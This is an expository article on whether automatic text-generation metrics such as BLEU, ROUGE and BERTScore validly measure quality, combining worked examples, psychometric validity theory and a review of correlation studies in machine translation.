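# Construct validity of automatic text-generation metrics: whether BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores measure the quality they are cited for

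## How the scores are computed and what makes a measurement valid

Automatic metrics for text generation are formulas or models that assign a numerical score to machine-written text. Most score a machine's translation or summary (the candidate) by its similarity to one that a person wrote for the same input (the reference). BLEU, the best known of these metrics, was introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries. Both are overlap metrics, which count the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the candidate shares with the reference.

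Researchers built such metrics because human judgement is slow and expensive. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual check of the summaries at the Document Understanding Conference, an American evaluation of summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours. Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra point out in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020; NLG is natural language generation) that researchers would make little progress if they waited a few days for human ratings after every small change to a system. They count about ten metrics in use between 2002 and 2014 and at least 36 new ones since 2015. They also note that researchers applied the old metrics to new tasks they were not designed for, such as image captioning.

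Researchers have since come to use these scores as evidence of quality. A paper might report that its new system gets a higher ROUGE score than an older one, and conclude that its summaries are better. The higher score means that the new summaries share more words, or more runs of words, with the reference summaries. The claim that they are also more accurate or easier to read needs further evidence. Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They use the term construct validity for how far the evidence justifies reading a score as a measure of the quality one wants to know about.

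### Counting shared words

Suppose a system has to summarise a report on a clinical trial, and the reference summary consists of one sentence:

> the trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths

Two systems produce these candidates:

> A: the trial found that the drug did reduce deaths
>
> B: according to the study mortality was no lower on the medicine

Candidate A omits one word, which reverses the result. Candidate B is a fair paraphrase. The reference has ten words, so it contains nine runs of two words (bigrams), eight of three (trigrams) and seven of four. Each candidate's counts against the reference are as follows.

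| Length of run | Runs in the reference | A: matched / total | B: matched / total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 / 9 | 2 / 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 / 8 | 0 / 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 / 7 | 0 / 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 / 6 | 0 / 8 |

All of A's mismatches come from the missing "not". Without it, A contains the bigram "did reduce", which is not in the reference. Two trigrams, "drug did reduce" and "did reduce deaths", and two 4-grams include that bigram, so they don't match either. The only word B shares with the reference is "the", which occurs twice in each sentence.

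Write $m_n$ for the number of matched n-grams, $c_n$ for the number of n-grams in the candidate and $r_n$ for the number in the reference. BLEU rests on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that match:

$$p_n = \frac{m_n}{c_n}$$

The count $m_n$ is "clipped", meaning each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can match only once. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the" would have perfect precision against the drug-trial reference, since each of its words occurs there. The reference contains "the" only twice, so clipping lowers the precision to 2/4.

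BLEU in its usual form, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r_1/c_1}\right)$$

Here $r_1$ and $c_1$ are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in words, and $BP$ is 1 whenever the candidate is at least as long as the reference. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours very short candidates. The fragment "the trial found that" has perfect precision at all four n-gram lengths, but it has only four words and the reference has ten, so its penalty and its BLEU score are both about 0.22.

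For candidate A, the precisions are 1, 7/8, 5/7 and 4/6. Their product is 0.417, and the fourth root of that is 0.803. A has nine words and the reference has ten, which gives a brevity penalty of 0.895 and a BLEU of about 0.72. Candidate B has a brevity penalty of 1, but none of its bigrams match, so the product of its precisions is zero and so is its score.

That zero comes partly from scoring a single sentence. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) explains that BLEU adds up the matches over all the sentences of a test set before dividing, and over a few thousand sentences some runs of four will nearly always match. A smoothed variant avoids the zeros for single sentences. In a whole test set, B would not reduce the score to zero, but it would lower it, because it adds 8 runs of four to the denominator and none to the numerator.

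BLEU's designers took single-word matches as a sign of adequacy and longer matches as a sign of fluency. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) quotes the standard definition of adequacy in translation research, which is how much of the meaning of the reference or source the translation also expresses. Candidate A has a single-word precision of 1, so on the designers' reading it should be fully adequate.

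ROUGE started from the other side. BLEU divides by the length of the candidate, whereas Lin divided by the length of the reference, which gives recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate recovers. This suits summaries, where the worry is that the system has left something out. Later papers often report the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1:

$$R_n = \frac{m_n}{r_n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-}n \; F_1 = \frac{2\,p_n R_n}{p_n + R_n} = \frac{2\,m_n}{c_n + r_n}$$

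The last form makes the arithmetic easy. For A, ROUGE-1 is 18/19, or 0.95, and ROUGE-2 is 14/17, or 0.82. For B, ROUGE-1 is 4/21, or 0.19, and ROUGE-2 is 0. (Software packages differ in how they treat word endings and punctuation, so published figures for the same texts can differ a little.)

When there were several references, Lin scored the candidate against each and kept the highest score. If a second reference were worded like B, B would score well. Lin treated this as a design choice that lets whoever picks the references steer the evaluation towards one aspect of summarising or another. A ROUGE score therefore always depends on the wording of the particular people who wrote the references.

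Lin was well aware that bigrams can mislead. His own illustration takes "police killed the gunman" as the reference and compares "police kill the gunman" with "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share exactly one bigram with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 cannot tell them apart, although in one of them the gunman does the killing. His remedy was ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, then

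$$R_L = \frac{L}{r_1}, \qquad P_L = \frac{L}{c_1}, \qquad F_L = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P_L R_L}{R_L + \beta^2 P_L}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of recall against precision. At $\beta = 1$ the good police sentence gets 3/4 and the bad one 2/4. The fix is partial even on Lin's own examples, because "the gunman police killed" also gets 2/4, level with the sentence that reverses the roles.

ROUGE-L does not fix the problem in the drug trial example. Deleting a word leaves the others in order, so all of A is a subsequence of the reference, and A again scores 0.95. B scores 0.19 for its two instances of "the". Another variant, ROUGE-S, counts every pair of words that appear in the same order in both texts, at any distance. All 36 of A's pairs are among the reference's 45, for an F1 of 0.89. Only one of B's 55 pairs matches, "the the", which Lin gave as an example of a spurious match, and B's F1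 is 0.02.

The drug trial example may look contrived, since it compares the smallest possible edit with a paraphrase that avoids nearly every word of the original. Sai and colleagues give a milder example from translation. The reference is "The grapefruit is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved." An incorrect candidate changes the first "loved" to "expensive", while an acceptable one reads "Grapefruit is my favorite fruit, but banana is her most beloved". By the formula above, the incorrect candidate gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.93 and the acceptable one 0.72. The wrong text again scores higher, but the gap is much smaller than in the drug trial example because this paraphrase keeps most of the reference's words. Overlap metrics misjudge a pair of texts more severely when the better text rewords the reference more freely.

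### Comparing vectors, learning from ratings, asking a model

The obvious way to improve on exact word matching is to give credit for words that mean the same. METEOR, from 2005, does this by matching word stems and synonyms, while embedding metrics compare numerical representations of words. Zhang and colleagues motivate their embedding metric, BERTScore, with an example. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning.

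BERTScore passes each text through BERT, a language model from Google, or through a similar model. The model turns every token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets a different one beside "river" than beside "loan". Two vectors are compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each token in one text is then paired with the most similar token in the other. This is greedy matching, and several tokens may pick the same partner. Averages over the pairs give recall, precision and F1:

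$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\max_{i}\, s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In these formulas the reference has $k$ tokens, the candidate has $\ell$, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the reference's $i$-th token and the candidate's $j$-th token. Recall is the average, over the reference tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any candidate token. Precision is the average, over the candidate tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any reference token.

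In the drug trial example, "mortality" in B can now pair with "deaths" and "medicine" with "drug", and each pair earns part of a point where ROUGE gives nothing. But A also scores high despite omitting "not". If every word is one token, A's nine words have the same vectors as their counterparts, and the closest match to "not" in A has a similarity of 0.6, then recall is 9.6/10, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.98. Real vectors would shift a little without "not", lowering the score by an amount that depends on the model, but the omission still has little effect because the formula averages over tokens and "not" is only one in ten.

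The first of two optional refinements weights each token by its rarity, on the reasoning that rare words are better evidence of whether two sentences match. The weight is the inverse document frequency, $\text{idf}(w) = -\log(\text{share of reference texts that contain } w)$. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs in one reference out of five gets a weight of 1.6, and a word that occurs in one out of a hundred gets 4.6. Negations are common words, so in most test sets "not" would count for less than "deaths".

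The second refinement makes the scores easier to read. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a floor $b$ by averaging the score over a million pairs of unrelated sentences, and report $(R-b)/(1-b)$ instead of $R$. If the floor were 0.8, a raw 0.9 would become 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of systems, but a raw score in one paper can't be compared directly with a rescaled score in another.

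Learned metrics replace a fixed formula with a model trained to predict human ratings of texts. Zhang and colleagues describe early examples, including BLEND, which fits a regression over 29 existing metrics; COMET and MetricX are later and much larger. A learned metric predicts whatever the raters were asked to rate, so one trained on adequacy ratings can at best predict adequacy ratings. Zhang and colleagues also note that the ratings are expensive to collect and that the trained model may do poorly on kinds of text absent from its training data.

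Model judges need no training on ratings. The user prompts a general language model to grade a text against a list of criteria, or to pick the better of two texts, with or without a reference (the literature calls this "LLM-as-a-judge"). The prompt can name the quality directly, such as by asking whether the summary contradicts the article, and a current model would very likely detect the missing "not" in candidate A. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews experience with such judges. These judges often agree with human raters better than the older metrics do, and better still when prompted to give reasons. Yet two prompts about the same quality can yield different scores, and judges may favour long or polished answers that are wrong, so naming a quality in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the score measures it.

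### What it takes for a score to measure something

Measurement theory developed around tests of people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that a tester postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Testers cannot observe anxiety directly, so they infer it from answers and sweating palms. The constructs that matter for generated text, such as fluency, adequacy and factual correctness, also cannot be observed directly and have to be inferred from the words.

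Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, carry the theory over to text generation. A test set is like an exam, each article to summarise is a question, and the system's average is its mark. The starting point is the classical equation

$$X = T + E$$

where $X$ is the observed score of a system, $T$ its true score and $E$ a random error that averages out to zero over repeated measurement. Reliability is the share of the variation between systems that comes from true differences:

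$$\rho^2_{XT} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_X} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_X}$$

Here $\sigma^2_X$, $\sigma^2_T$ and $\sigma^2_E$ are the variances of observed scores, true scores and errors. Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variance in observed scores is noise, to 1, when none of it is. It depends on which systems are compared. If they are all about equally good, $\sigma^2_T$ shrinks while the noise stays the same, so a metric that looked reliable on systems of widely varying quality looks unreliable on these.

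Since nobody can observe $T$, reliability has to be estimated, and Xiao and colleagues use two estimates. One is test-retest stability: score the same outputs twice and correlate the two sets of scores. ROUGE passes perfectly, because the same texts always give the same count, while a model judge may not. The other is consistency across the test set. If one summariser gets 0.39 and another 0.42, would the order survive a different selection of articles? The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha,

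$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left[1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sigma^2_{Y_j}}{\sigma^2_X}\right]$$

where $J$ is the number of test items, $Y_j$ is a system's score on item $j$ and $X$ is now its total over the items. Two items show how it works. If both rank the systems identically and with equal spread, the variance of the total is twice the sum of the two separate variances, and alpha is 1. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the two quantities are equal and alpha is 0. Alpha is in general a lower bound on the reliability.

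Reliability doesn't establish what a score measures. Xiao and colleagues separate random error, which hurts reliability, from systematic error, which hurts validity. Their example is a language exam whose marking scheme rewards specialist knowledge, so candidates without that knowledge consistently lose marks. This error doesn't average out. It becomes part of $T$ in the equation above, so reliability statistics can't detect it. Candidate A's ROUGE-1 score will be 0.95 every time it is computed, but that consistency doesn't show that the score measures quality.

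According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (2011), the prevailing view in the first half of the twentieth century was Kelley's, from 1927, that the problem of validity is whether a test really measures what it purports to measure. In practice, testers often chose an outside measure they trusted, called a criterion, and reported the test's correlation with it. That is enough for some purposes. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something he does care about.

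Lin validated ROUGE by correlating its scores with human scores from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2003. The judges had estimated how much of the content of one human summary each candidate covered. A high correlation would therefore support ROUGE as a measure of how well a candidate covers a reference summary, but it would only weakly support ROUGE as a measure of fluency or truth, because the judges were not asked about either.

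The criterion used to validate a test may be no better a measure than the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl imagine testing for compulsive rigidity by whether a patient counts the dots in a figure, with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist explains one rating by saying that the patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it is arbitrary to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test. Human ratings of summaries can be just as haphazard. Noise in the ratings also limits how strongly a metric can correlate with them, since the correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A metric with reliability 0.9 cannot correlate above 0.67 with ratings of reliability 0.5, even if both measure the same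 quality. A low correlation may therefore result from unreliable ratings rather than a poor metric.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a test can outgrow its criterion. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it agreed roughly with what felt hot. It then proved more regular than the human sense, a physical theory explained why, and now nobody corrects a thermometer by touch. A defender of automatic metrics could argue that a metric might overtake its raters in the same way. That is possible, but the thermometer had more support than its agreement with touch. It also gave steady melting points and a nearly linear relation to the pressure of a gas, and physical theory explained its readings. No comparable theory connects shared n-grams to the quality of a summary, and the drug-trial example shows how easily overlap and quality can diverge.

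When no single criterion is adequate, validity has to be judged from a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam, which could reflect either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits anxiety. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Agreement with other measures of the same construct is called convergent evidence, and separation from measures of different constructs is called discriminant evidence. A standard layout for both, the multitrait-multimethod table, crosses several qualities with several ways of measuring them. For ROUGE as a measure of accuracy, discriminant evidence is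 harder to obtain, because the score would have to track accuracy more closely than it tracks similarity of wording.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) combined these ideas into one account, in which validity is a property of how people interpret scores and act on those interpretations, not of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had already written, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, someone might conclude from A's ROUGE-1 of 0.95 that A uses nearly the same words as the reference, that it is about the same subject, or that it reports the trial's result correctly. The first conclusion is trivially true, the second is a reasonable inference, and the third is false. Whether ROUGE is valid therefore depends on which inference is meant. Messick adds that scores also depend on who takes the test and in what setting. An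 interpretation of ROUGE that held for the news summarisers of 2003 may fail for today's language models, which reword far more freely.

Messick names two general ways an interpretation can go wrong, and the drug trial illustrates both. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of what it should cover. If the construct is agreement with the trial's finding, ROUGE counts "not" as one word among ten and does not measure its effect on the sentence's meaning. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score changes for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick's example is a subject-knowledge test that requires so much reading that poor readers fail it whatever they know. Similarly, Candidate B reports the finding correctly but loses nearly all its marks because of its vocabulary.

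What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, as Messick concedes. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a firm that needs its translators to use fixed terminology would want B to lose marks for writing "medicine" where the house term is "drug".

Messick's account is demanding. It makes validity a matter of degree and of argument, and it includes the social consequences of using the scores. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this strays from the point. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, puts the same idea in terms of truth, so that a test is valid for an attribute exactly when it is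 true that its scores measure that attribute. This definition depends on what "measure" means, and the paper examines how that meaning differs between theories of measurement, including classical test theory.

The two views can lead to different conclusions about text metrics. Suppose that across twenty summarisation systems ROUGE correlates well with human ratings of quality. On Messick's view, this is some evidence for interpreting ROUGE scores as quality, to be weighed with the other evidence. On Borsboom's view, it establishes little, because the correlation could arise even if quality had no effect on the score. The stronger systems may, for example, have had more practice at the house style in which the references are written. Borsboom's first condition, that the attribute exists, may also fail. "Summary quality" may be several separate things, such as accuracy and readability, that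 can rise and fall independently, in which case there is no single attribute for ROUGE to measure.

ROUGE partly passes the causal test, because content coverage does affect the score. When a system leaves out a fact, it usually leaves out the words for it, and recall drops. But wording also affects the score, and in the drug trial example its effect is much larger. Restoring the missing "not" in A would make the sentence true and raise its ROUGE-1 by only 0.05, while rewording the reference into B lowers the score by 0.81 without changing the finding.

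A claim about what a score measures can fail before anyone collects ratings. Cronbach and Meehl count mathematical analysis of the scoring procedure as evidence about validity, alongside sources such as group differences and the effects of coaching. Their example is a family of "empathy" tests, in which a judge briefly observes a stranger and then predicts the stranger's answers to a questionnaire. Researchers had taken accurate predictions as a sign that the judge could read that particular person. Analysis of the arithmetic showed that the score also depended on habits the judge applied to everyone, so it could not be evidence of an ability to read a particular person.

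## What the formulas can and cannot register

When a paper concludes from a higher ROUGE score that a system's summaries are more accurate, the conclusion rests on a chain of four inferences:

1. The scores of the two systems come from the same calculation.
2. More shared words mean more shared meaning.
3. A summary closer in meaning to this particular reference is a better summary.
4. "Better" here means more accurate, which is the quality the paper names.

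Different kinds of evidence test different links. Studies that correlate scores with human ratings test whether shared words correspond to quality, and they bear on accuracy only if the raters judged accuracy. Experiments that alter a text's meaning or wording and measure the change in score test the link from words to meaning. Systems tuned to raise a score show whether closeness to the reference still indicates quality once someone exploits it. Tests of truthfulness, and of whether a metric can distinguish one quality from another, bear on the last link. The formulas and the programs that compute them bear on the first three.

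### Whether two scores come from the same calculation

A BLEU or ROUGE score is repeatable only if everyone runs the same program with the same settings. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system's output in twelve language pairs in several common ways, which differed mainly in how they split the text into tokens before counting. One program may treat "rich-text" as a single token while another splits it, which changes both the number of n-grams and the number that match. For German to English, the same translations scored 31.2 under one scheme and 33.0 under another, on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The gap averaged about 1.0 points over the twelve pairs, and Post notes that such differences are often larger than the gains papers report for new methods. Ignoring capital letters raised the 33.0 to 34.2.

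The number of references matters even more. An English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Post also tried to work out which configuration seven influential papers had used, but couldn't tell for four of them, including the one that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To address this, he wrote SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the references itself, applies a fixed tokenisation and prints a short string recording the settings.

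ROUGE has the same problem, and some of the software that computes it is faulty. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce the score, and many used packages with defects that produce wrong scores.

Newer metrics also depend on the software and computing environment used to run them. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) scored one system's translations with two versions of the software for COMET, a learned metric. With the newer version, the English-to-German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, while the English-to-Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. Because the shifts go in opposite directions, no constant correction would make the old and new scores comparable. For summaries, *AllSummedUp* (2025) reports that BERTScore and the similar BARTScore correlate weakly with human judgement, and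 that the correlation changes with the computing environment.

Differences in how scripts compute a metric, such as their choice of tokeniser, do little harm when researchers score the old and new systems with the same script. They matter when researchers copy the older system's score from an earlier paper, because a one-point gain may then come entirely from the tokeniser. These faults are also the easiest to fix, because researchers can agree to use the same scoring program.

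### How many sentences share one BLEU score

Even a perfectly reproducible count may be a poor measure of meaning. BLEU accounts for word order only by matching runs of words, and Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how much disorder that allows. They cut a sentence wherever two neighbouring words do not form a bigram of the reference. The pieces can then go in any order without lowering the score, because every match lies inside a piece and the sentence length, which determines the brevity penalty, stays the same.

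The drug-trial reference was "the trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths". Take a fair paraphrase, cut at the mismatches:

> the trial / showed / that the drug did not / lower / mortality

The sentence has ten words and five matched bigrams: "the trial", "that the", "the drug", "drug did" and "did not". Its precisions for runs of one to four words are 7/10, 5/9, 3/8 and 2/7, for a BLEU of 0.45. In general, a sentence of $k$ words has $k-1$ places where two words meet. If $b$ of these are matched bigrams, the other $k-1-b$ are cuts, which leave $k-b$ pieces and therefore

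$$(k-b)!$$

possible orders. Here that is $5! = 120$. One of them is "mortality that the drug did not showed lower the trial", which also scores exactly 0.45. Reordering may occasionally create a new match by accident, but that can only raise the score.

Callison-Burch and colleagues gave the example of a real translation of 18 tokens with 10 matched bigrams, which can be arranged in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders that preserve those bigrams. For some sentences from one of the best systems in a 2005 evaluation, the number exceeded $10^{73}$. ROUGE-2 allows the same reorderings, since it also counts bigrams. ROUGE-1 allows any order, while ROUGE-L is stricter.

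A word missing from the reference can be replaced by any other missing word without changing the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "black" and "helicopters" would have scored the same as two of the words in their translation. Replacements that keep the sentence grammatical are more worrying. If "showed" becomes "denied" in the paraphrase above, the sentence reads "the trial denied that the drug did not lower mortality". This is the opposite result, but the BLEU score is still 0.45.

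Equal scores therefore don't imply equal quality, and a score can rise without any improvement in the text. How often this happens is a separate question. Callison-Burch and colleagues call their argument "a theoretical point", and the formula limits it. As a translation approaches the reference, $b$ approaches $k$ and the number of possible orders falls sharply. The candidate that lacked "not" has only two. Current systems also don't produce scrambled sentences, so the argument holds up best for fluent substitutions like "denied".

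### What the matches consist of

In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) examined which word matches make up ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. Both metrics add up pairs of matched words, so it is possible to calculate how much of a score comes from any given kind of pair. For a set of news summaries from 2008, trained annotators had already marked which phrases expressed the same piece of information. On average, pairs inside such phrases contributed only 25% of the ROUGE score and 15% of the BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound, because Deutsch and Roth chose the most favourable pairing wherever a word could pair in several ways.

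Deutsch and Roth then sorted the pairs by grammar. Function words such as "the" and "of" accounted for 54.6% of ROUGE, and words inside noun phrases for 58.7% (the categories overlap). Matches of a whole subject, verb and object accounted for 0.3%. That last figure is somewhat harsh, since "Reese ran" and "Reese sprinted" would not count as a match, but the 25% figure doesn't depend on grammar and also supports their conclusion that the scores mostly show whether two summaries discuss the same topic.

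ROUGE may still be useful for comparing systems despite this. If every system summarises the same articles, they will all match the topic words and function words, and that shared part of the score cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The value of the comparison then depends on where the remaining difference comes from. Deutsch and Roth's comparison of two summarisers is mildly encouraging. The newer one scored higher both on ROUGE (41.9 against 39.2) and on subject-verb-object matches alone (7.1 against 5.8). But the gain was 7% on ROUGE and 22% on subject-verb-object matches, so most of the improvement was diluted by words that any summary of the article would contain.

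### One reference out of many

Even a metric that captured shared meaning would compare the candidate with just one of the many texts that a competent person could have written. Koehn (2011) shows ten translations of a single Chinese sentence and remarks that the same translators would produce more versions the next day. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators encode the correct translations of ordinary sentences in a compact form and found billions for each.

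Summaries vary in content as well as wording. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries against each other in three collections where several people had summarised each document. The average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100. In one collection, the ROUGE-1 scores of human summaries of the same document differed by about 35 points on average, while the scores of all the systems' outputs differed by less than 20.

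The researchers also drew references at random a hundred times, ranked the systems after each draw and compared the rankings. With one reference per document, BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly or moderately in two of the collections, and a few pairs ran in opposite directions. On the collection with the most systems, ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. BERTScore was unstable on another collection, though that one had only four systems to rank. Every metric gave stable rankings on the third collection, which the researchers attributed to its very short summaries. Having far more documents than the other two may also have helped.

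Adding more documents or references reduces the random error from differences between writers, but not the systematic error from habits that all the writers share. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found that standard reference translations cluster around "translationese", the stiff phrasing that translators carry over from the source language. A translation in natural German then scores lower because its phrasing is natural. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, describe a worse case. In many datasets where a system must turn a table into prose, the references state things that are not in the table, so a system that invents similar things gets a higher score. Neither BLEU nor ROUGE can correct for this, because neither formula takes the table, article or source sentence as an input.

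Adding references helps BLEU less than one might expect. Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, added paraphrased references and got only slight gains in agreement with human judgement, even when people had written the paraphrases to be as varied as possible. Part of the reason may be that a candidate translation can match parts of different references. Callison-Burch and colleagues give the example of a translation that contains both "carry" and "take", each from a different reference, although both translate the same source word. Each added reference covers more good translations but also allows more of these mixtures.

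### The highest score a summary can reach

Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, points out that evaluations with several references usually average the scores, whereas Lin's original rule kept the highest. The average can reach 100 only if the references all contain the same n-grams, so a score of 42 is usually closer to the best possible score than it looks. For example, if two ten-word references share four words and the summary is also ten words long, copying one reference gives a recall of 1.0 against it and 0.4 against the other, an average of 0.7. No mixture of the two does better, because each of the four shared words matches both references and each of the other six matches only one, giving at most 14 matches out of 20.

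People score well below this ceiling because they write without seeing the references. When Schluter scored human summaries from a 2004 news evaluation against the other human summaries of the same articles, they got 39.92 on ROUGE-1 and 9.39 on ROUGE-2. A program that copied whole sentences from the articles, and chose them with the references in view, reached 50.5 and 19.61. It made a separate selection for each score. The sentences that were best for ROUGE-1 got only 13.87 on ROUGE-2, so no single summary was best on both. A system that passes 40 on ROUGE-1 on this dataset has therefore found words that several references share, but it has not overtaken human writers in a way that matters to readers.

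The highest score that copied sentences can reach also depends on the dataset. The same kind of program reached about 64 on ROUGE-1 for Wikipedia articles and 84 for judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, where the summaries are much longer. A score of 45 is close to the limit on the news articles and far below it on the judgments.

Schluter also proved that finding the sentences with the highest possible ROUGE under a length limit is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in reasonable time. Her proof turns a network of points into a document. Each sentence lists one point and its neighbours, and the reference lists all the points. Choosing the sentences that match the most reference words then means choosing the points whose neighbourhoods cover most of the network, a known hard problem. The difficulty hardly matters in practice, since a simple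 procedure that adds the best-scoring sentence at each step got 50.5 on the news articles, while an exact solver got 49.91. The simple procedure probably came out ahead because it could cut off its last sentence at the length limit and the solver could not. Disagreement between the references holds scores down, and a better search does not change that.

Unrelated texts can get a high raw BERTScore. *RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics for answers to Reddit questions, recommends reporting a random baseline's score next to the actual score.

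### How often the bad cases occur

These arguments prove that BLEU and ROUGE can score some texts wrongly, such as scrambled sentences, reversed findings, and good summaries that use different words. They cannot show that either metric fails as a measure of average quality. If real systems rarely produce the first two kinds of text, and all produce the third about equally often, the better system may still get the higher average score. Whether these conditions hold depends on the systems and cannot be determined from the formulas.

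The rarity of an error is less of a defence when it is the error readers worry about. If one summary in a thousand copies its reference except for a missing "not", the average ROUGE-1 falls by about 0.005 points out of 100. The ranking of systems stays the same, but a reader who took the score as evidence that the summaries report their trials correctly would not learn of the error.

In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) compares the metric to viral load in trials of AIDS drugs. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, does not measure how long or how well patients live, but it can stand in for those outcomes. According to slides by Murray on the approval of HIV drugs, companies had to run confirmatory studies of clinical outcomes until 1997, and viral load counted as a validated endpoint only after that. Reiter thinks BLEU likewise makes sense only where studies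 have shown that its scores correlate with direct evaluations of how useful the systems are.

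## Correlation with human judgement in machine translation

How much BLEU's bad cases matter depends on how often real systems produce them, and researchers can only find that out by having people rate the same translations. Machine translation has the most evidence of this kind. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between systems and collects human ratings of the entries, which its organisers also compare with the metrics' scores.

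In a correlation study, researchers gather translations of the same texts from several systems, score them with the metric, have people rate them, and calculate how well the two sets of numbers agree. In a system-level study, each system supplies one pair of numbers: its metric score over the whole test set and its average human rating. In a segment-level study, each translated sentence or passage supplies one pair. If $x_i$ is the metric score of system $i$ and $y_i$ its human rating, the Pearson correlation is

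$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Spearman's $\rho$ applies the same formula to the ranks of the systems instead of their scores. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair of systems. If the metric and the raters put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then among $N$ systems

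$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

System-level correlations are usually much higher than segment-level ones, because averaging reduces random error, though not systematic error. For example, if BLEU scores for single sentences have random errors of about ten points, averaging over 1,000 sentences reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, to roughly 0.3 points.

### The first validation and the first counterexamples

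Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced BLEU in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* and validated it on Chinese news translated into English. They compared three commercial programs and two human translators. Ten native English speakers who saw only the English, and ten native Chinese speakers who also knew English, rated the translations of 50 sentences on a five-point scale. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

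Those figures rest on five data points, two human translators and three programs, and the humans scored far higher on BLEU. Any measure that distinguished human translations from the software output of 2002 would have correlated strongly with the ratings. The English-only raters also could not check the translations against the Chinese, so the 0.99 is evidence about readability.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU to help developers check the effect of daily changes to a system and, in a phrase that Reiter quotes, "weed out bad ideas from good ideas". They expected it to work when averaged over a whole test set but did not expect it to judge single sentences well.

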